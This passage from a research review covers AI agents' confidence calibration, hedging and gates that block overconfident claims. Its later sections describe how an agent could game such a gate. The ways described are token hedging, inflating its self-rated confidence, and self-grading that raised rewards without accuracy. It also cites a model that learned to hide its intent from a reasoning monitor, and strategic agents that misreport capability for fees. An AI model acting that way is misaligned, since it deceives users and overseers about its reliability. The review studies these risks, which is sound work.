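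Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to estimate its own chance of success more accurately. At every step, the agent chooses an action and states the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. After the attempt ends, the training software rewards each estimate with 1 minus its Brier penalty against the final outcome. In a failed attempt, an early estimate of 0.90 earns 0.19 and one of 0.20 earns 0.96. RLCR applies the same penalty to confidence in a single answer.

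Hathidara first trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a text adventure game. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the AUROC of the trained confidence was still 0.63–0.81, so the agent had learned more than step number and output length.

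He then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. The calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of this drop came from the agent becoming less confident overall. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent completed about a fifth of its tasks both before and after training.

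Discrimination also improved, though less. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Some of the improvement appeared at the first step, before the agent had received any response to an action. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. When Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, the agent did get better at distinguishing attempts at the same task in the first few steps.

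### Search tools and code tools

How much to trust an agent's stated confidence also depends on which tool it used. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, ACL 2026) tested a small model in three settings: with no tool, prompted to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with that tool. The table shows the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, using only questions it got wrong in all three settings.

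| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (facts) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Python | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, so the model can detect that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question, and the model may treat having searched as "due diligence". Their explanation also supports Empirica's use of test results.

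The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model used search only for factual questions and Python only for mathematics. The model also had only 3 billion parameters. Even in the best case, running code left the model 87% confident in answers that were wrong.

Calibration training helped the search agents, but the results depended on the reward. With the RLCR reward, the small model's calibration error on NQ fell from 53 points to 9, but its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same score when confidence is zero, which can give the model too much incentive to settle for wrong answers with low confidence. Xuan and colleagues' own reward, which gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, kept accuracy at 46%, but the calibration error was still 30 points.

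### What a gate could use

A gate needs an estimate that is available before the agent makes a claim, has a usable cut-off and stays reliable on new tasks. None of the three methods has met all of these requirements in tests.

| Method | Available before the claim | Usable cut-off | Stable on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTC | Yes, once the run is finished | Yes, on tasks like those used for fitting | Sometimes |
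| ARP | Yes, if the software can read activations | Errors of at most 7 points in the test | Not tested |
| Training on outcomes | Yes, from the first step | Only for broad bands of confidence | Not tested |

As with Empirica's tests, the estimate for a final report can come after the last step, and waiting until then can make it much better. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on three sets of difficult research questions. The agent's stated confidence at the end of a run had an average AUROC of 0.85, while no signal tested halfway through averaged more than 0.60.

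Early confidence may be a poor predictor of success because agents often abandon one line of search for another, so it describes a path the agent later drops. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change. Changes were rarer in command-line tasks, and stated confidence was more useful there, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through.

Li and colleagues' end-of-run result is much better than the result of the reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues' agents rated their own searches, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers judged a finished patch without running it. Li and colleagues also found that restarting after a low final confidence gave higher accuracy than making the agent reconsider during the run, with a similar number of steps.

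Stated confidence can separate successes from failures well and still not provide a safe cut-off. If Li and colleagues' gate had allowed only answers with a final stated confidence of at least 90%, it would have blocked about 76% of the failures. But about 62% of all runs failed, so roughly a third of the answers it allowed would still have been wrong. Stated confidence needs recalibrating before a gate can compare it with a floor such as 0.85.

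Recalibration may leave very few claims that the agent can state without a hedge. In Hathidara's live test, only 56% to 66% of the most confident tenth of early steps belonged to successful attempts. Success didn't reliably rise with confidence within that group, so he advises treating high confidence as a single band. A gate could use that band to decide which tasks the agent should attempt, but not to let the agent say without a hedge that it will succeed.

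Stability on new tasks is the least tested requirement. Mammen and colleagues fitted and tested their methods within one environment at a time, and Hathidara trained a new agent for each environment. HTC has been tried on unfamiliar tasks, with calibration errors from 3 to 50 points. A designer should therefore grade a few hundred runs of any new kind of work and reset the cut-off before relying on these estimates. Claims based on searches should be checked separately from claims based on code the agent has run.

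## Errors made with full confidence, and the cost of hedging

Suppose a bridge opened in 1934, but all ten of the agent's samples give 1931, and similar claims have been right 95% of the time. The evidence supports a confidence of 0.95, and an unhedged answer conveys about the same. The gap is therefore about zero, and the gate lets the agent state the wrong year as fact.

Even a perfectly calibrated agent makes confident errors, because one in twenty of its claims at 95% confidence can be expected to be wrong. Recalibration can correct confidence that is too high for a whole kind of question, but the agent can't correct the remaining errors until it gets new evidence about the particular claims.

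Yona and colleagues call these confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. An agent with a search tool could look up the date, but a gap of zero between its stated and actual confidence would not prompt it to search.

### Removing errors by declining to answer

Confidence signals are often well calibrated, but they separate right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85. A model can therefore avoid most of its errors only by also withholding many right answers.

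Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to measure how many right answers are lost when errors are reduced. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then recalibrated the scores until the calibration error was only about 1.4 points. At an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. This loss came from the overlap, not from poor calibration. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only from about 0.95, well above any value they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

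The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model first gets 75 right and 25 wrong. After the cut, it gets 36 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 59, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. With the same distributions, limiting errors to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers.

The AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers are lost. A signal that identified 42% of the errors perfectly and couldn't distinguish the rest from right answers would also have an AUROC of 0.71. It would cut errors from 25% to 14.5% without losing any right answers, whereas the simulated signal would lose about 14% of them for the same reduction. But cutting errors to 5% would lose 66% of the right answers, compared with 52% in the simulation. For this reason, Yona and colleagues ask researchers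 to plot the whole curve of right answers against errors, and to show that a new method keeps more right answers at the same error rate.

Real models seem to have the same tradeoff. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most of the leading models compared rarely declined to answer and made many errors. The models that declined more often made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, and no model combined few errors with many right answers. These results date from 2025, so newer models may perform differently.

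Better probes would reduce this loss of right answers if the model already holds the information needed to spot its errors. Yona and colleagues doubt that it does, partly because models in one study learned to confess deliberate rule-breaking but not factual errors. They take this to suggest that the models don't represent those errors internally. This evidence depends on the methods tried so far, so a better probe could overturn it. The probe would have to be much better, though, since more than a quarter of the right answers are still lost at the top of the range they found.

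### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues propose that the model should answer anyway and hedge each answer according to its own uncertainty. They measure the model's confidence in an answer as the share of repeated samples that don't contradict it. For example, "May 1931" doesn't contradict "1931", but "1934" does. A plain statement would then mean the model would probably give the same answer again, and a hedge would mean it might give a conflicting one.

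The paper's argument that faithful hedging is feasible, because a hedge only has to match the model's internal state, holds as far as honesty is concerned. But the model that gives 1931 in all ten samples is faithful when it states 1931 as fact, even though the answer is wrong. A faithful hedge is also not always useful. In the paper's example, the model has 60% confidence in a set of answers, and the hedge helps the user because 60% of those answers are right. If only 30% were right on some subject, "probably" would describe the model's state accurately but mislead the user. The confidence therefore still needs recalibrating, although that is much easier than finding the individual errors.

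The table shows the simulated effect of hedging on the same distributions, using the earlier gate, which allows a plain claim only at a confidence of 0.85 or more. The penalties are unchanged: 10 for a wrong plain claim, 3 for a wrong hedged claim, 2 for declining and 1 for hedging a true claim.

| Per 100 questions | Assert everything | Decline below 0.85 | Hedge below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stated plainly | 75 | 25 | 25 |
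| Wrong, stated plainly | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| Right, hedged | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Declined | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| **Total penalty** | 250 | 175 | 147 |

Neither policy removes the three confident errors, which are wrong claims stated without a hedge. Hedging does better than declining because the user still gets 50 right answers that they would not get if the agent declined.

However, this result assumes that a wrong claim does much less harm once hedged. If the penalty for a wrong hedged claim were above about 4.3, declining would be better. The right penalty depends on how readers respond to a hedge.

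### How people respond to hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A human described which piece to place, and GPT-4.1 chose one from 24 similar pieces. The 210 participants took the human's role and decided whether to accept each choice. Only 36% of the choices were right. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages.

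| What the participant saw | Wrong choices accepted | Right choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong choices | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| Original message and the puzzle board | 30% | 65% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones at all. Messages that described the piece helped a lot, even without a hedge, because participants could compare the description with what the human had asked for. Adding hedges helped further when their placement was based on the right answers, which no working system has.

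When the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, the improvement over the description alone was small and not statistically significant. People accepted fewer of the right choices that got a hedge (49%, down from 87%) and more of the wrong choices that got no hedge (62%, up from 56%). The increase may be chance, but people who see hedges on some messages could plausibly take an unhedged message as a sign that the choice is safe. If so, a gate would make the model's confident errors more persuasive.

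The model's confidence was an unusually poor signal on the choices used in this study, with an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Of the 42 choices the model hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all choices. So the experiment shows that badly placed hedges don't help, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a signal with an AUROC of 0.79.

It also gives a rough check on the penalties. When the researchers hedged wrong choices, acceptance of those choices dropped from 59% to 34%. If harm is proportional to acceptance, the penalty for a wrong hedged claim should be about 5.8 instead of 3. Hedging in the simulation would then incur a penalty of 208, more than the 175 for declining. People may discount a hedged fact more than a hedged puzzle move, so the figure is only a guide, but a designer shouldn't assume that a hedge removes most of the harm.

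More detailed information about uncertainty isn't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, one saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw uncertain words shaded red. Participants could also follow links or search the web before deciding.

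None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% with no display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, and the differences weren't significant. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, up from 67.4%). The scores for reasoning steps were meant to encourage caution, but they made people check less (they clicked links on 32% of questions, down from 56%). Villavicencio and colleagues think people may have used the scores to judge the answer instead of looking for outside evidence.

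The experiment used the model's raw confidence scores, which were often too high, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from better scores. It suggests that designers should measure whether users still check claims, as well as whether they feel appropriately doubtful.

### Whether users prefer decisive answers

A company might object that users want firm answers and will see hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal concerns facts, not creative writing, and that in a long answer a hedge can cover just one date or line of code.

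Evidence on first impressions partly supports the objection. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. Most participants also saw an indication of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

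On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The confidence marking therefore affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and neither effect was large.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness mattered far more than how the chatbot had presented it. Trust fell most after wrong answers marked as confident. Firm wording therefore makes a slightly better first impression but reduces trust more when users discover an error. Outside an experiment, many users never discover the error, and a company that looks only at immediate ratings would still have a reason to prefer firm wording.

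Participants rated a single screenshot and made no decisions with consequences. Because confidence was unrelated to correctness, the experiment also can't show whether a good confidence signal helps people choose which answers to trust.

Interviews with eight other users revealed a more basic problem for a gate. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Warren and colleagues also found that several people switched between meanings during the same interview. The software therefore can't assume that a listener will take the intended probability from a number, however precise the number may look.

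People can learn how to interpret a system's stated confidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only the confidence it reported, and told them the answer after each of 50 trials. People given an overconfident AI initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

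The task was much easier than judging a real model. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.998, so people only had to work out how high it should be before they trusted an answer. People can't correct for a confidence signal that ranks answers badly. Most users also don't find out immediately whether an answer was right, and some never do.

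### Hedges as a writing style

A model may also learn to sound uncertain without using its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that training could teach it a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. Its hedges might look sensible on average, but it would hedge obscure facts it knows well and state famous facts plainly when guessing.

Some hedging already seems to be a matter of style. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counted markers of "performed" hesitancy, as opposed to genuine doubt, in text written by a model, human experts and human non-experts. The model's text had about twice the density of these markers (0.114, against 0.057 and 0.058 for the two human groups). Since the human groups were nearly identical, the difference doesn't come from a lack of expertise.

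*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) tested the connection more directly by working out the internal confidence behind each hedging phrase a model uses. The phrases mostly kept a similar order of confidence across tasks, but the confidence levels behind them were hard to tell apart and shifted with the task and its difficulty. Larger models used the phrases more consistently but didn't distinguish them any better. The same model may therefore use "probably" for one level of confidence in geography and another in medicine.

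Imitating human phrasing isn't necessarily a fault. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that people will understand and trust expressions of uncertainty only if these resemble human ones to some degree. But the phrase should depend on a real estimate. One way to test this is to change the estimate, keep the question the same, and see whether the wording changes. A software layer that chooses the phrase from an estimate, like Cochinescu's, has this dependence by design, but its phrases are only as accurate as its estimates.

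### A calibrated number behind a plain sentence

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) gives an example of a well-calibrated model that still misleads. It answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it states every answer as "The answer is X", without hedging, and a user who believes them all will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling attributes this to training on human preferences, in which raters tend to favour fluent, confident answers over hedged ones.

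He concludes that the remedy is to train for humility in communication rather than to improve measures of calibration. The example doesn't quite support ruling out better measures. Its calibration error is zero only because the error is calculated from a number that the user never sees. If an unhedged statement conveys 97% confidence, scoring the wording instead gives an error of 27 points, so the measure works once it uses stated confidence.

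DeVilling proposes dividing the confidence of the wording by the strength of the evidence, so that 1 is ideal and higher values mean overclaiming. He presents this as a principle rather than a finished measure, since he has no reliable way to score the evidence. A ratio also exaggerates small gaps at low probabilities. A claim worded at 5% with evidence for 1% gets a ratio of 5, while an unhedged claim at 95% with evidence for 50% gets only 1.9. Subtracting the evidence from the wording gives gaps of 4 and 45 percentage points, which better reflect how badly the listener is misled.

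A test published in September 2026 shows the same problem in real models. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, introduced the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, which gives three separate scores:

- restraint is the share of questions that the model declines or hedges
- avoidance of plain falsehoods is 1 minus the share that it answers wrongly without a hedge
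- calibration is 1 minus the calibration error of its unhedged answers, using a number that the model gives when asked separately

The overall score weights them at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The first two overlap, since they differ only by the share of questions the model answers plainly and correctly.

The 3,000 questions concern invented people and places, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and documents with the answer blacked out. A model should therefore decline or hedge nearly all of them. Şenol and colleagues analysed 14 models running without search or extended reasoning. The table shows the scores of four of these models, converted to percentages.

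| Model | Declined or hedged | Plain falsehoods | Plain answers that were right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 39% | 14 points |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 20% | 42 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 12% | 37 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 9% | 74 points |

Haiku was the most restrained of the 14 models, but Sonnet had a slightly higher overall score (0.81 against 0.80) because its confidence matched its accuracy much better when it did answer. Across all 14, restraint didn't reliably predict calibration, though a moderate connection could go undetected in such a small group.

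The benchmark contains few questions that deserve a plain answer, so it can't show whether a model hedges too much. Şenol and colleagues checked for excessive hedging on the document questions by restoring the missing text. In 95.8% of pairs, the models held back when the answer was missing and gave it correctly when it was there. They had no such check for the other three types of question.

The software also recognises hedges poorly. Compared with human labels on a sample of 560 responses, its restraint scores were about 14 points too low on average, with a smaller error for the Claude models than for the others. The ranking was still fairly accurate, but the shares of plain falsehoods are probably too high, especially outside the Claude family.

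Even so, GPT-5.4-mini looks much like DeVilling's example. It had the second-best calibration of the 14 models but gave unhedged false answers to 63% of the questions. Only 12% of its unhedged answers were right, and with a calibration error of 37 points, its average confidence in them can't have been above 49%. If the wording of those answers conveyed 95% confidence, the average gap was at least 46 points. A gate that requested the model's confidence before releasing each answer could have blocked many of them. However, some of those answers were probably hedged already, given the labelling errors, and the separate question about confidence may have prompted the model to reconsider.

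False answers from Gemma 4 31B are harder to catch. Its plain answers were right 9% of the time, but its average confidence in them was between 66% and 83%. At the upper end, the average gap between the confidence a plain sentence conveys and the model's own would be only 12 points, so a gate relying on the model's own confidence would let many of the false answers through. To catch them, the gate would need evidence from outside the model, such as a search that finds no trace of the invented person.

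## Whether models act on their confidence, and whether they can game the gap

A gate would be unnecessary if models hedged, searched or declined on their own whenever they were unsure. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested how closely seven models' actions followed their confidence. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind those of late 2026. The researchers measured each model's confidence by asking it questions directly, then gave it similar questions in a setting where it had to act.

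### Bets, searches and challenges

In the first experiment, the models bet on questions from Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen. No model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

Most of the models could do the arithmetic. In a warm-up with a fair coin and lopsided odds, every model except the small Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side. Seeing the market's odds doesn't explain the result well either, because a model that moved its estimate part of the way towards the odds should bet less, but still on the same side. Each model also chose mostly the same sides when the researchers changed the goal of the betting, so the bets followed something stable, but apparently not the confidence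 the researchers measured.

The second experiment gave the models trivia questions and a search tool. The models were told that the tool was reliably correct and that they should use it only if unsure. Pal and colleagues write in their introduction that models often didn't use the tool even when their confidence was near zero. They measured a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model always searches less as its confidence rises. Most correlations were positive but well below 1, and those for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were about zero.

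In the third experiment, the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model would keep the answers it had high confidence in and give up the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

Calibration correlated only weakly with consistent behaviour. The rank correlation averaged 0.17 across all the tests, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. These figures are very uncertain because they cover only seven models, but they are no reason to expect that calibrating a model's confidence will make it act on that confidence.

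None of the models stored a calibration gap. The closest test of whether storing one would help was an instruction to end each answer with a confidence percentage. The instruction made three open models more consistent when challenged, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 when confidence was estimated from repeated samples, but by only 0.01 when it was estimated from token probabilities.

### Confidence at the moment of action

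A model that did act on its confidence would still need that confidence to be accurate when it acted. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested this with a chess variant in which each player can secretly transfer the king's royal status to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal, and the software recorded the true answer.

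Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. If its confidence had been well calibrated, at least 31 of those pieces should have been royal, but only one was.

| Model | Captures at high confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger token limit | 10 | 4 |
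| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 |

The last four samples are too small to rank those configurations. Captures are also a biased sample, because the pieces that are easiest to take are less likely to be royal. The royal piece may have been impossible to identify. No predictor that Joshi tried, including one with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat equal probabilities once the royal status could have moved. So the low hit rate isn't evidence of bad play, but a player who can't tell which piece is royal shouldn't claim a 50% chance of being right.

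Flash-Lite's stated beliefs may not have driven its captures. On 91 turns, it made a capture and had named at least two candidates. The captured piece was among those candidates only 24 times, about as often as expected by chance. In one game it put 70% and 20% on two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal. A test that measured only wins would count this as a success.

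A gate that let the agent act whenever its stated confidence was at least 50% would have allowed all 62 captures, whereas a gate that used the agent's record on such captures would have put actual confidence at about 2%. The record has to be specific to high-confidence captures, because they accounted for about 99% of the model's excess Brier loss on captures, compared with guessing evenly. An average over all captures would hide most of the problem.

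### Evidence that confidence drives refusals

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Pal's. The researchers gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, and estimated confidence from recalibrated token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with an option to decline.

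GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and did so more often when its earlier confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline. Confidence predicted its choice much better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

To test whether confidence affects the decision to decline, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards doubt, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence. They had built the steering direction partly from the model's probability of declining, so some effect on refusals was to be expected. But about two thirds of the effect came through changes in the model's confidence, and a quarter through a change in how it turned confidence into a decision.

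The two findings are compatible, because confidence can influence an action without determining it. Pal's correlations for tool use were also mostly positive. Kumaran's task also made it easy for models to act on their confidence. The prompt told them that it was better to be safe than sorry, and they only had to output a single number, whereas Pal's models had to turn their confidence into a bet or a tool call.

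A model may also decline at a different threshold from the one its user wants. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to decline if its confidence was below a given threshold, it declined more often as they raised the threshold, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma rarely declined at any threshold below 80% until the researchers reworded the prompt.

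*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models almost never declined to answer, whatever the penalty for an error. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned nothing, and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points. By Chow's rule, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10 points, and 99% when it is 100. Telling the models to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

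Declining to answer when confidence is low may also prevent few errors. When steering raised the share of questions that Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers were therefore nearly as accurate as the ones it gave when its confidence was low.

Part of the reason may be that confidence reflects commitment as well as evidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, four models rated their confidence in their answers on a ten-step verbal scale before learning that they could later withdraw them. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. They predicted which answers the models would withdraw better than they predicted correctness, by a median AUROC difference of 0.13. Recalibrated token probabilities predicted correctness better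 than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and showed no reliable difference between predicting correctness and predicting withdrawal. A gate that can read token probabilities should therefore not rely on the model's own rating alone.

### A probe that detects errors but not failures

The activations can also contain information that doesn't appear in the model's answers. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly altered the answer to an earlier step, for example by adding 1. In all five configurations they tested, a probe distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 on types of error missing from the probe's training data.

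The models' wording did not reflect this. None of the four configurations without extended reasoning hedged in any of its 258 answers. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave either the lowest or the highest, and their answers were wrong about equally often in both cases.

However, the same probe couldn't predict whether the altered step would make the final answer wrong, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53. The activations may still contain this information, because the researchers had trained the probe to detect alterations, not failures. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems.

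Goel and colleagues tried three responses when the probe flagged a likely error. Telling the model to recheck its work did not clearly help. Regenerating the earlier step broke right answers nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones. The best method generated several continuations and kept the one the probe scored as least likely to be an error. On Llama-3.1-8B it fixed four answers and broke none, but these numbers are very small, and the method used about ten times as much computation.

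Regenerating the step also cut the share of altered problems that set off the probe's alarm from at least 96% to 32–39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. The absence of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. An alarm is still a good reason to check the earlier steps before the agent states the result, but a gate can't treat the probe's output as the probability of success.

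### When self-assessment knows less than the agent

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that requiring an agent to withdraw any conclusion its self-assessment rejects, a rule he calls a veto, can make the agent worse. In philosophy, *epistemic akrasia* means believing something while judging that one isn't justified in believing it.

In his main example, an agent uses sound reasoning to find a security flaw in software. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error. The warning happens to be mistaken. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment, yet keeps its conclusion.

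This needn't be stubbornness, because the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion may use information about errors that the self-assessment can't use. Agolli cites a study by Orgad and colleagues in which, for one model on one set of questions, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when they asked the model. That shows only that the activations held more information than the model reported. To fit Agolli's description, the agent would also have to use this information when deciding which conclusions to keep, and he says that nobody has shown this for an existing system.

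He illustrates the downside of the veto with 1,000 conclusions that each drew a warning. Of these, 900 rest on defective reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. An internal signal leads the agent to keep 95 of the sound conclusions and 45 of the defective ones. The self-assessment has no access to this signal but uses a separate check, which judges 920 of the 1,000 correctly.

The veto changes the outcome only when the agent would keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. This happens in 101 cases, and the conclusion is sound in 57 of them. The self-assessment is therefore wrong in most of the cases where the veto matters, even though it is right 92% of the time overall.

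Suppose a model earns 1 point for reporting a sound conclusion, loses 1 for reporting a defective one, and loses 0.2 for running a check that always finds the truth. Agolli's figures then give these totals.

| Treatment of the 101 disputed conclusions | Sound conclusions reported | Defective ones reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report without checking | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Withdraw | 38 | 1 | 37 |
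| Check first | 95 | 1 | 73.8 |

The numbers are invented, and they assume that reporting a defective conclusion does as much harm as reporting a sound one does good. Designers of wording gates usually assume it does more harm. About 56% of the disputed conclusions are sound, so under the penalties used earlier in the report, the expected loss is 4.4 for stating one plainly, 2.0 for declining and 1.9 for hedging. Blocking the plain statement would be right, but the agent should keep the conclusion and have it checked if possible.

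This fits Agolli's proposal that an adverse self-assessment should prompt a check and can limit what the agent says or does, but should force a withdrawal only if evidence shows that this improves the agent's judgement in the disputed cases. Applying this to a gate means measuring accuracy on the claims it blocks as well as overall accuracy.

Agolli also warns against rewarding agreement between conclusions and self-assessments. An agent can reach perfect agreement by dropping every conclusion its self-assessment rejects, or by approving everything it keeps. The calibration gap has the same weakness, because changing either of its two numbers can close it.

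### Three ways to pass the gate

None of the experiments so far rewarded a model for getting a claim past a gate, but training might. Suppose an agent is about to state that a bridge opened in 1931. Its stated confidence is 0.95, its actual confidence is 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.10. The gap is 0.55, and the agent can reduce it in three ways without learning anything about the bridge.

One way for an agent to get past a gate that blocks unhedged claims is to lower its stated confidence. This serves the gate's purpose if the reader notices the doubt. But the agent could also lower only the number that the gate checks, perhaps by adding a general disclaimer at the end of a long report, where few people will connect it with the uncertain claim. Constant hedging would also satisfy the gate.

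If the gate relies on the agent's own report of its actual confidence, the agent can also inflate that report. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested a similar incentive on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by letting the models' grades for their own work determine their rewards. The grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially for summaries, where quality is harder to define. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, though some overconfidence remained.

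The third way is to change the signal the software reads. If the gate uses sampling consistency, a model can pass by answering 1931 every time. Agolli cites a study by Shafayat and colleagues in which prolonged training on agreement with the model's own majority answer ended in "sudden and complete performance collapse". He also cites Baker and colleagues, who found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning eventually taught it to hide its intent from the monitor. Both studies suggest a signal can lose its value once it becomes a training target, though neither trained a model to pass a confidence gate.

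Rewarding accurate confidence, as RLCR does, penalizes exaggeration, but only weakly when the model's actual confidence is just below the gate's threshold. Suppose the gate requires a reported confidence of 0.85. Under RLCR's Brier penalty, raising the report from an honest 0.40 to 0.85 reduces the expected reward by 0.45², or about 0.20. Raising it from an honest 0.80 reduces the expected reward by only 0.0025, so any larger bonus for passing the gate would make exaggeration worthwhile.

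### An agent that earns a fee for each task

A model could have a similar incentive without any gate if its developer profits when people rely on it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In its setup, a user has two tasks in succession. For each one, she can do the work herself, which always succeeds but takes effort e, or pay an agent a smaller fee c, which the agent keeps even if it fails. Success is worth r to her.

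She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above

1 − (e − c) / r

If success is worth 10, the user's effort costs 4 and the fee is 2, this threshold is 0.80. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents maximise their fees. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or strategic, or how capable it is, and she sees how well it performs only if she delegates.

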